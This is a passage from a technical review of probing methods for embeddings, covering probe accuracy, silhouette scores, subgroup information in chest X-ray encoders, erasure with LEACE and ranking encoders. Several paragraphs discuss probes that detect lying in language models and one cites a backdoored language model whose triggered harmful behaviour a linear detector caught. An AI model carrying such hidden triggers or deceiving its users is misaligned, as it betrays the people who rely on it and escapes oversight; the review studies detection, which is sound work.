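| Correlation of predicted and true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The correlations were computed from averaged patch vectors, and the other rows from the CLS vector. Pretraining clearly organised the embedding around the positions more than chance would, but most of the embedding's variance was still unrelated to them. The related variance was concentrated in the 32 to 64 directions with the most variance overall.

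Some of these gaps depend on the choice of penalty and metric. Tuning the penalty instead of fixing it doubled the probe R² for random weights to 0.66. The correlations also make the transfer between styles look better than it was, because they ignore errors of scale. After Kutluozen and colleagues recalibrated the pretrained encoder's predictions on half of the new style, the R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

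A probe can decode a property more accurately even when that property explains a smaller share of the embeddings' variance. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the probe R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger encoder may represent more properties, which leaves a smaller share of the variance for any one of them.

A sensitive attribute can be easy to recover from an embedding even when its reverse R² is low. Sex, for example, could account for 0.5% of an embedding's variance and still be readable almost without error. The linear measures also give low scores to an embedding that represents a factor faithfully but along a curve.

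### Low accuracy is not proof of absence

It is risky to conclude from low probe accuracy that an embedding lacks the information, though researchers have often done so. Sourget and colleagues show this in a study of six chest X-ray models. These are CLIP-type models, which learn by matching images to text, here mostly radiology reports. The researchers predicted patients' race from the image embeddings with a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer. The table shows the mean AUC.

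| Model | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was near chance for five of the six models. Like the silhouette score, it depends on distances, and directions unrelated to race can dominate those distances. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no pattern either. A linear probe reached 0.82 on CXR-CLIP's embeddings, although someone who relied on the plots and the nearest-neighbour classifier would have concluded that those embeddings contain almost nothing about race.

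For BioViL and BioViL-T, the linear probe was also near or below chance, and only the network found a signal. The largest gap between the two was for sex in MedCLIP, where the linear probe scored 0.59 and the network 0.94. These embeddings may encode the attributes in a way that no flat boundary can capture, or the linear probes may have been poorly trained. Sourget and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for the linear probes, and the one for sex in MedCLIP did worse than nearest neighbours (0.59 against 0.71), which is odd. Standardising the embeddings and training the probes for longer would help tell the two explanations apart.

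Low accuracy can also come from how the researcher defines the label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other. But the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so a single flat boundary can't separate the two colors on both turns. A sex probe could fail in the same way if some feature that distinguishes the sexes pointed in opposite directions for children and adults. Training a separate probe for each age group would reveal this problem.

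### Simple or flexible probes

A small network can find information about a label that a linear probe misses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for using the most flexible probe available when the aim is to estimate how much of this information an embedding contains, because a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate.

Such an estimate would be hard to interpret. An embedding can't contain more information about the label than the input does, and if the encoder discards nothing, it contains exactly as much. A perfect probe would then give the same result for the embedding as for the raw image. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accepts that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently complex probe measures the information in the input, which reveals little about the embedding.

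Those who prefer simple probes want to know how accessible the information is. A linear probe is easy to interpret because the next layer of a network or a simple classifier could read the label in the same way. But accessibility is hard to define in general, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objected that nobody had done so rigorously. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, so a probe that needs one to reach high accuracy scores worse than a probe that reaches the same accuracy with a simple rule.

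*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) suggests that a probe should have the same form as the part of the model that would use the information. This works well for audits. If a hospital plans to train a logistic regression on frozen embeddings, a linear probe shows what information that classifier could use, but it may miss a risk if the hospital plans to train a neural network instead. For privacy, the most flexible probe is the relevant one, because the concern is what a determined outsider could recover.

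Flexible probes are also easier to trust in audits than Hewitt and Liang's results might suggest. Sourget and colleagues kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, so the network's AUC of 0.94 for sex can't come from recognising patients it had already seen. The network may still have predicted sex from other features in the embedding, such as the shape of the chest, but that would be a valid finding in an audit.

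Reporting both kinds of probe takes little extra work. In Rahbar's main experiments, a small network scored within 0.02 of the linear probe when predicting site, which is good evidence that a network of that size could extract no more information about site than the linear probe did.

### Testing the probe on a second dataset

All the accuracies so far, except those from the test with a changed visual style, come from test data that resemble the training data. If most women in a dataset come from one hospital, the same is true in the test set, and a probe for sex that relies on signs of the hospital will score well. It could not use those signs to identify women in data from a new hospital.

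Probes for truthfulness in language models can score highly on one dataset and fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes that separated true from false or honest from dishonest text scored above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train them. Probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements also worked on the other four. But a probe trained on a dataset of lies in which the usual expectations were inverted had an AUC of only about 0.28 on those statements. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the probe used a real signal but ranked the new examples in the wrong order. It had probably learned a property associated with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that truthfulness probes often fail on new tasks.

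Testing a probe on a second dataset helps only if the suspected confound is not linked to the label in the same way there. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a language model's lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But the lies on all three topics came from the same template, so the probe may have recognised the template. *Rift* acknowledges that a stricter test would use a different format. Likewise, data from a second hospital is a poor test of a sex probe if that hospital has the same scanner and the same imbalance between women and men.

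Accuracy can also fall sharply at a new site just because the embeddings have shifted by a constant. If a second hospital's scanner adds 4 to every value in the six-point example, group A is at 4, 5 and 6 and group B is at 9, 10 and 11. The old boundary at 3.5 assigns everyone to B, and accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC is still 1, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Reporting both numbers shows whether the probe's direction no longer separates the groups or only its threshold is wrong. Subtracting each hospital's mean from its embeddings corrects the problem here, but it works properly only if the hospitals have similar shares of each group.

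Datasets can share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on all its datasets together, and the probe did well on every one, so a shared direction existed that the single-dataset probes had missed. Similarly, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe trained on one dataset and restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions nearly matched a probe trained on the target dataset. However, the search for those directions used labels from the target dataset, so the result shows that a transferable probe was possible, but not that it could have been found from the first dataset alone.

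## Whether the model uses the subgroup information

A probe measures only what the embedding contains, even if it works at every hospital. A model uses subgroup information if changing only that information would change its output.

The two pneumonia classifiers from the start receive the same embeddings, but one may use the patient's sex while the other ignores it. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second measures signs of pneumonia. One classifier predicts pneumonia whenever the second coordinate is above 0, so sex makes no difference. The other adds half of the first coordinate to the second and predicts pneumonia when the sum is above 0, so the cut-off on the second coordinate is −0.5 for women and 0.5 for men. The silhouette score and the probe accuracy for sex are the same for both classifiers.

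### Information the task does not need

A probe's success shows that a property is useful for the task only if training discards everything the task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether it does, using encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. A small neural network then predicted the tense of new sentences from each encoder's output, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

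| Encoder | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, past tense only | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, past tense only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, average | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Recurrent network, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% | 63.9% | 62.9% |

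Making tense useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2 points. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors at the encoder's input, since the probe's accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% when those vectors started out random. Even then, its accuracy was about the same whether or not tense was useful for the task.

The filtering was imperfect, because the rules for identifying tense matched the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters a and b and trained an encoder to decide whether two strings started with the same letter. They also inserted a c at a random position in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller encoders did the task equally well but gave lower probe accuracy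 for the c, which suggests that larger encoders keep irrelevant details because they have spare capacity.

Later experiments that changed a model's internal vectors support the same conclusion. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors of BERT, a language model, and measured the effect on its behaviour. Probe performance for a property was not correlated with the property's importance to the task. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a more precise removal method. Removal had the largest effect at layer 11, although probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers.

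Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to find candidate properties, then intervening on the model to test them. They also describe a case where decodability is enough. In one study of a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt set off, a simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. A safety filter can use such a detector whether or not the harmful behaviour depends on the direction the detector uses.

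### Removing or swapping the subgroup direction

A removal test has five steps.

1. Record the model's outputs on held-out inputs.
2. Find the direction that carries the subgroup label, using separate training data.
3. Remove that direction from the held-out embeddings, and check with a new probe that the label is no longer decodable.
4. Pass the altered embeddings through the rest of the model, without retraining it, and measure how much the outputs change.
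5. Repeat step 4 after removing a random direction instead.

If *w* is the probe's weight vector, removing its direction replaces each embedding *x* with

x − (x · w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the probe's direction *w* from an embedding *x* lowers the score of a linear classifier with weights *v* by (x · w)(v · w) / ‖w‖². If v · w is zero, no one's score changes, however accurate the probe was. In the pneumonia example, w is (1, 0). The first classifier has v = (0, 1), so its scores stay the same. The second has v = (0.5, 1), so removal lowers women's scores by 0.5 and raises men's by 0.5.

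Step 5 needs the random direction because almost any damage to a network makes it worse. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, another language model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. The loss stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions. This difference is strong evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information. An older removal method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting from word frequencies alone (2.90). That method probably destroyed other useful information too, so a study that used only that method would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

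If the output stays the same after the subgroup information is removed, that is weaker evidence than a changed output. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use that copy instead. A changed output can also mislead if removing the subgroup information also removes a confounder.

Activation patching swaps the subgroup information instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on a woman's scan and saves the embedding's component along the subgroup direction. They then run the model on a man's scan, replace the same component of his embedding with the saved one, and compute the output from the changed embedding. In the pneumonia example, the man's score from the second classifier rises by 1, while his score from the first doesn't change.

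Comparing error rates by group measures harm, not whether the model uses the subgroup information. If pneumonia produces fainter signs in women's scans, the first classifier misses it more often in women even though it ignores the sex coordinate. A classifier that uses sex may have equal error rates because it corrects for that difference. Both tests are worth running, but comparing error rates requires labels that are equally reliable for every group.

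Testing the existing classifier after removing the subgroup information shows what that classifier relies on, while retraining it before the test shows how a new classifier would behave without the information. Belrose and colleagues did both with a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT embeddings of short biographies. They measured the typical gap, across professions, between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier identified correctly.

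| Embeddings and classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender removed, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender removed, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

More than half of the original classifier's gap depended on the removed direction, but the retrained classifier still had most of the gap without it.

### What removal leaves behind

Early removal methods left much of the gender information in embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for reducing gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word by one vector. Both methods defined a word's bias as its position along a gender direction, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One set that position to zero for words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse". The other trained new vectors with most of the gender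 information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg ran k-means with two clusters on the 1,000 words that were originally the most biased. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

| Method | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
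| Train with a gender coordinate | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that a linear probe would have worked. The clusters do show that a linear probe would have worked on the 1,000 words, because two k-means clusters always meet at a flat boundary. The figures would probably be lower for more typical words, since the words tested were the most stereotyped in the vocabulary.

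Both methods targeted a gender direction defined by a few word pairs, so the mean vectors of male- and female-biased words could still differ along other directions. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for all convex losses, including log loss, some linear predictor can beat a constant one if and only if the groups' mean vectors differ.

If the groups share a mean, a linear predictor with a convex loss can't do better than giving everyone the same output. Its average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean, and convexity makes its average loss over the group at least as high as the loss at that output. Giving everyone the output at the shared mean therefore does at least as well. If the means differ, giving a small weight to the difference between them lowers the log loss below that of the best constant.

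The removal method LEACE makes the group means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions in which the group means differ, and reverses the rescaling. With two groups, it removes only one direction.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors and the data used to fit the removal. A nonlinear classifier can still separate groups with equal means, such as the tight and broad groups in the earlier example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what remained after applying LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four encoders, and averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones.

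| Test after removal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the data used to fit the removal | 0.500 |
| Linear probe on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result follows from the mathematics, so an auditor can't use it to judge how well the removal works on new people.

Equal overall means can also hide differences among people with the same diagnosis, as He and colleagues show with chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to remove was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

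Suppose a linear diagnostic score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for normal ones, with or without a tube. The average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE makes these averages equal. If the gap between collapsed and normal lungs stays at 1, scores for images with a tube have to fall by 0.77 relative to images with the same diagnosis and no tube, a difference that did not exist before the removal.

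In the real data, treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones, and the diagnostic probe's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The altered embeddings still revealed more about the tube than the diagnosis alone does, because an attacker could predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.771. The overall AUCs don't show this, since the best attack on the altered embeddings reached 0.804, while someone who knew only the diagnosis could reach 0.886.

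The alternative from He and colleagues makes the means equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. It raised the diagnostic AUC to 0.865, and the attacker's AUC within diagnoses was almost the same, at 0.767. They also tested a method that subtracts the part of each embedding that a regression predicts from the attribute, much as Kim, Kim and colleagues did in the study described at the start. This method made the tube easier to detect within diagnoses, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 over the original embeddings. The subtraction depends on whether each patient has a tube, so it can add a difference between patients who were otherwise alike.

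The same problem may explain why the gender gap returned in the biographies. LEACE made the overall means for men and women equal, but the gap is the difference between men and women within each profession.

### Separable groups and wrong labels

The best evidence that separability matters in practice comes from studies of mislabeled training data. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) use the law of total probability, the weighted-average formula given at the start, to predict which patients the wrong labels will harm.

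Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women and records 25% of sick women as healthy. Among images that indicate a 60% chance of disease, 60% of the men and 45% of the women are labelled sick. If the images reveal sex, a model can learn both figures, and with a 50% cut-off it misses the sick women. If they don't, it learns the average of 52.5% and flags both sexes. For images that indicate a 55% chance, however, the average is 48%, so a model that learns the average misses the sick patients of both sexes.

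Jones and colleagues tested this on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured separability by training image classifiers to predict the group, so the results show how well the group can be predicted from the images, not from a particular embedding. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained disease classifiers, and tested them against the original labels.

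Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group when separability was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. However, all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below it were skin or retina photographs, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain part of the pattern.

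They also froze each disease classifier and retrained its last layer as a linear probe to predict the group. The probe's AUC rose with separability in models trained on the wrong labels, but had no significant association with it in models trained on the original labels. Like the image segmentation results described earlier, this suggests that mislabelling one group leads a model to encode group membership.

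Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, compared separable and inseparable groups within one set of mammograms. The task was to identify dense breast tissue. A classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer perfectly (AUC 1.00) but identified three randomly assigned groups no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The researchers relabelled 30% of patients in the second-densest category as not dense, in one group at a time.

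They set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set, whose labels were either correct or had the same errors as the training data. The table shows the share of dense images in the mislabelled group that the model flagged.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong training labels, correct validation labels | Wrong labels in both |
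|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, the small manufacturers' groups lost the most. The model probably learned to give their dense images lower scores, while the much larger Hologic group largely determined the cut-off. When Hologic was the mislabelled group, the cut-off fell along with its scores, so Hologic lost little. Instead, the model wrongly flagged 23% of GE's non-dense images, up from 17%, although GE's labels were correct.

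Wrong validation labels make some correctly flagged dense images count as false alarms, which raises the cut-off. Hologic's detection rate then fell to 0.518. All three manufacturers had a separability of 1.00, yet the mislabelled group's loss ranged from about 2 to 40 percentage points, depending on its size and the validation labels.

### Warning sign or by-product

Researchers often present encoded subgroup information as a warning sign. The chest X-ray model in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* encoded age and race as well as sex, with AUCs of 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. It also wrongly classified female, young and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients. The researchers suggest that the encoding could explain these errors, but they don't show that it does.

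Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that decodability by itself doesn't explain unfairness. If a disease affects 80% of women and 20% of men, a perfect diagnosis predicts sex with 80% accuracy in a group with equal numbers of women and men, even if it contains no other information about sex. Making the embeddings' distribution identical for both sexes would make that perfect diagnosis impossible.

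If embeddings have the same distribution in two groups, a classifier that uses them has to flag the same share of each group. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income, making the distributions nearly identical increased the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. In a Dutch census dataset, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Matching the distributions only among people with the same outcome reduced the gap to 0.08 in Adult and 0.03 in the Dutch data. But in a third dataset, about crime in US communities, both approaches increased the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

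Jones and Glocker prove a related limit for an idealised model with unlimited data. Such a model keeps only the subgroup information that helps predict the training labels, so removing it discards useful information if new data follow the same pattern as the training data. Removal makes sense only if the information was useful because of a bias that will be absent when the model is deployed.

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove information about sex, race and age from chest X-ray embeddings, then trained new diagnostic classifiers. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often the classifiers misclassified sick patients as healthy. It isn't clear that the original classifiers had used age itself, because the removal may also have taken out signs of disease that are more common at certain ages.

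The removal did not improve privacy. An attacker could tell about as well as before whether a patient's record was in the training data, and all 72 associations between encoding strength and this risk in the CheXpert data were statistically equivalent to zero. The type of classifier mattered far more. With one encoder, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network, although the two classifiers performed about equally well at diagnosis.

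The two views of encoding are largely compatible. Jones and colleagues show that separability can concentrate the harm from wrong labels in one group, while Parikh, Petersen and colleagues show that removing group information can create new disparities. High probe accuracy is therefore a good reason to check the labels and compare error rates by group, but it does not by itself justify removing the information. Low accuracy does not guarantee safety, because wrong labels for an inseparable group can harm every group equally, and comparing groups would not reveal that harm.

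## Using the scores to rank encoders

Developers choosing among several encoders often pick the one with the highest probe accuracy or silhouette score. Whether that is a good choice depends on how they will use it, because the best encoder for one purpose can be among the worst for another.

### How the scores came to stand for quality

Researchers began using probe accuracy to rank encoders through self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns from unlabelled data, for example by giving two crops of the same photograph similar embeddings. A self-supervised encoder doesn't predict classes, so its developers can't report its classification accuracy directly. Instead, they report the accuracy of a linear probe for object classes, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. This practice is called linear evaluation. According to *Big Self-Supervised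 Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), most work on self-supervised learning at the time used it as a main measure of quality.

*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists nearest-neighbour classification and full fine-tuning as two other common tests. Full fine-tuning continues to train the whole encoder on the new labels.

Researchers used silhouette scores when they had no labels or wanted a measure that didn't depend on one task. *Contrastive Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which compares encoders for time series, states that "a high silhouette score indicates good representations". *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses a label-based silhouette to measure "local" clustering ability and the adjusted Rand index after k-means to measure "global" clustering ability. The term "local" doesn't fit the silhouette well, because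 the score averages each point's distance to every other member of its class.

*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) reports label-based silhouette scores for four encoders of internet traffic on two datasets. Seven of the eight scores are negative, and the lowest is −0.50. The paper reasonably infers that the embeddings group traffic by patterns other than the labels. It also suggests that the embeddings may not contain enough information for the tasks, which a probe could show but a silhouette score can't.

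### Quality depends on the task

Suppose one encoder produces the six points from the earlier examples, with group A at 0, 1 and 2 and group B at 5, 6 and 7. A second encoder puts all of group A at 0 and all of group B at 5. The second encoder has a silhouette score of 1, compared with 0.725 for the first, and a probe separates the groups without error for both encoders. But a later task might require telling the third member of group A from the other two. A threshold at 1.5 does this with the first encoder, but it is impossible with the second because all three members have the same embedding.

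A ranking of encoders needs a stated purpose. For transfer (training a classifier for new labels), the relevant measure is accuracy on those labels. For retrieval, it is how many of the closest items are relevant, and for clustering, it is how well the clusters match groups that matter to the user. For fairness, developers have to compare the final system's error rates between subgroups.

Even "transfer" is ambiguous, since developers may freeze the encoder or fine-tune it. Linear evaluation predicts fine-tuned accuracy well among similar encoders. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) found an almost linear relationship between linear-evaluation accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy for one architecture trained for 50 to 3,200 passes through the data. *Big Self-Supervised Models* found a linear relationship among networks of different depths and widths.

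Probe accuracy may not predict performance after fine-tuning when encoders were trained by different methods. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and according to the *Cookbook*, their inventors argued that linear evaluation was uncorrelated with performance after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change how encoders rank on clustering. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered photographs from nine broad classes and measured the match with the labels by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which has the same scale as the adjusted Rand index. DINO, another self-supervised encoder, scored 0.72 and a masked autoencoder 0.44. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, DINO scored 0.65 and the masked autoencoder 0.66.

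*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that linear and nearest-neighbour tests best predicted, on average, how encoders would rank on eleven other datasets. Fine-tuning on a small share of the original labels was a better predictor of how they would rank after fine-tuning on those datasets. A developer who plans to fine-tune should therefore rank the encoders with a small fine-tuning trial.

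In that study, the results of the linear and nearest-neighbour tests had a correlation of 0.99 on normalised embeddings. But the two kinds of classifier gave very different results for race in chest X-rays. Object classes probably account for much more of the variation in these image encoders' embeddings than race does in the X-ray encoders' embeddings, so distances reflect object class better than race. An encoder's position in an ImageNet ranking is therefore weak evidence about how it represents a subgroup.

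### Why more separation can be worse

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether encoders that separate their training classes more are also more useful for other tasks. They trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet eight times with each of nine losses (the quantities that training minimises). The standard loss is softmax cross-entropy, the multi-class log loss described earlier.

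They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance over all images)

using cosine distance. This resembles a label-based silhouette, but it compares each class with the whole dataset instead of the nearest other class. They then froze the encoders and trained logistic regressions on eight other image datasets. The table includes four of the losses and one of the datasets, photographs of 196 models of car.

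| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Car accuracy, frozen | Car accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

The standard loss separated the ImageNet classes least and gave the best frozen embeddings for most of the other datasets. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

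Different losses could affect transfer for reasons other than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770, and transfer accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This makes it much more likely that separation, or something closely tied to it, causes the drop in transfer accuracy.

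The explanation is the same as for the six points. ImageNet labels cars only by general type, such as "sports car". A loss that pulls all sports cars together removes differences that a classifier would need to tell car models apart.

Separation helps when the new task uses the classes the encoder was trained on. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new linear classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on 40,000 images that the encoders had not seen, the encoders trained with the standard loss did worst. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the best encoder separated classes slightly more than one trained with the standard loss, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

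These results count against both scores. The standard loss came last on both class separation and linear-probe accuracy for the ImageNet classes, although its embeddings transferred best. The problem is the choice of labels, so replacing a distance-based score with a probe doesn't fix it.

Fine-tuning nearly removed the differences (last column of the table). The losses mainly affected the last few layers of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially. Developers who will fine-tune the encoder can therefore largely ignore class separation. The study covers only encoders trained with labels on one moderately sized dataset, and Kornblith and colleagues note that larger datasets with more classes might weaken the trade-off.

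### Good probes and good clusters

Finding unlabelled groups is a different task from transfer. For example, a researcher ran k-means on the embeddings of X-rays labelled as showing collapsed lungs and found a large cluster of patients with chest drains. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) cites this case and studies which encoders are best suited to such searches.

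In one study, researchers trained image networks on broad classes, each made up of four subclasses whose labels the networks never received. One dataset had 13 broad classes, such as "bird" and "furniture". The researchers then clustered the embeddings within each broad class and compared the clusters with the four subclasses. They also trained linear probes to predict the subclasses.

The hidden subclasses were hard to recover. In a preliminary test with VGG-16, an older image network, labeling each cluster with its most common subclass gave 37% accuracy, compared with 25% for putting everything in one cluster. The same kind of network identified the broad classes with 86% accuracy.

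Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, but the match between clusters and subclasses went up and down, even between neighbouring layers. The match was best at the third-to-last layer in VGG-16 and at the last layer in ResNet-50, so comparing the two networks at their final layers would put VGG-16 at a disadvantage.

Nguyen and Kornblith also reused the encoders trained with nine losses to cluster four new datasets. The standard loss had been the best for linear transfer, but dropout, label smoothing and sigmoid often gave better clusters, most clearly for cat and dog breeds. Squared error gave the worst clusters and cosine softmax the second worst. In the earlier study, class separation was 0.35 for the standard loss, 0.42 to 0.46 for dropout, label smoothing and sigmoid, and at least 0.64 for squared error and cosine softmax. Clustering may therefore improve with slightly more separation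 than the standard loss produces and get worse with much more, but nobody has tested this directly.

They report that vision transformers clustered less well than ResNets with similar performance, but in their own tests on the 13 broad classes, the transformer was only 81.3% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the ResNet. The training set had only about 68,000 images, and transformers usually need more, so the transformer may have clustered less well because it was poorly trained. Lowe and colleagues, who used encoders trained on all of ImageNet, did not find that transformers always cluster less well. On the nine-class photographs, DINO's transformer scored slightly higher than its ResNet (0.72 against 0.70), while with another training method, MoCo-v3, the transformer scored lower (0.62 against 0.70).

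Nguyen and Kornblith found that clusters matched the subclasses much better when they built the broad classes from unrelated subclasses, so the result depends on the training labels as well as the architecture. When they trained the same network three times, the runs scored almost the same but mostly grouped different images together. A ranking of encoders by such scores can therefore stay the same even if the clusters change between runs.

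### Accuracy and clusters, layer by layer

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* compares probes and clusters within two larger networks, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. Its clustering algorithm identifies dense regions separated by sparser ones. In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost linearly through the network, while the adjusted Rand index stayed close to zero until the last few layers.

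| Layer of ResNet152 | Share of 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 148 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 151 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 153 | 83% | 0.60 |

At layer 148, half of an image's neighbours belonged to its class, yet the clusters barely matched the classes. The gap was even larger in iGPT, a model that learns to generate images without labels. The adjusted Rand index between its clusters and the classes was essentially zero at every layer, although 35% of an image's neighbours around layer 20 belonged to its class, compared with about 0.3% by chance. A ranking based on clusters would put iGPT at the bottom despite the class information in its neighbourhoods.

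The index also depends on how fine the labels are. The thesis repeated the comparison with only two labels, animals and objects. In the vision transformer, the index peaked at only about 0.11 after block 7, while probe accuracy kept rising until about block 11. Later blocks had more than 150 clusters made up almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects, but these held only 16% of the images.

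Splitting a group into many clusters lowers the adjusted Rand index even if every cluster is pure. If women in an embedding fell into 50 equal clusters and men into 50 others, the index for sex would be only 0.02. A researcher who ranks encoders by this index should therefore also report how pure the clusters are.

### Silhouette scores as a substitute for labels

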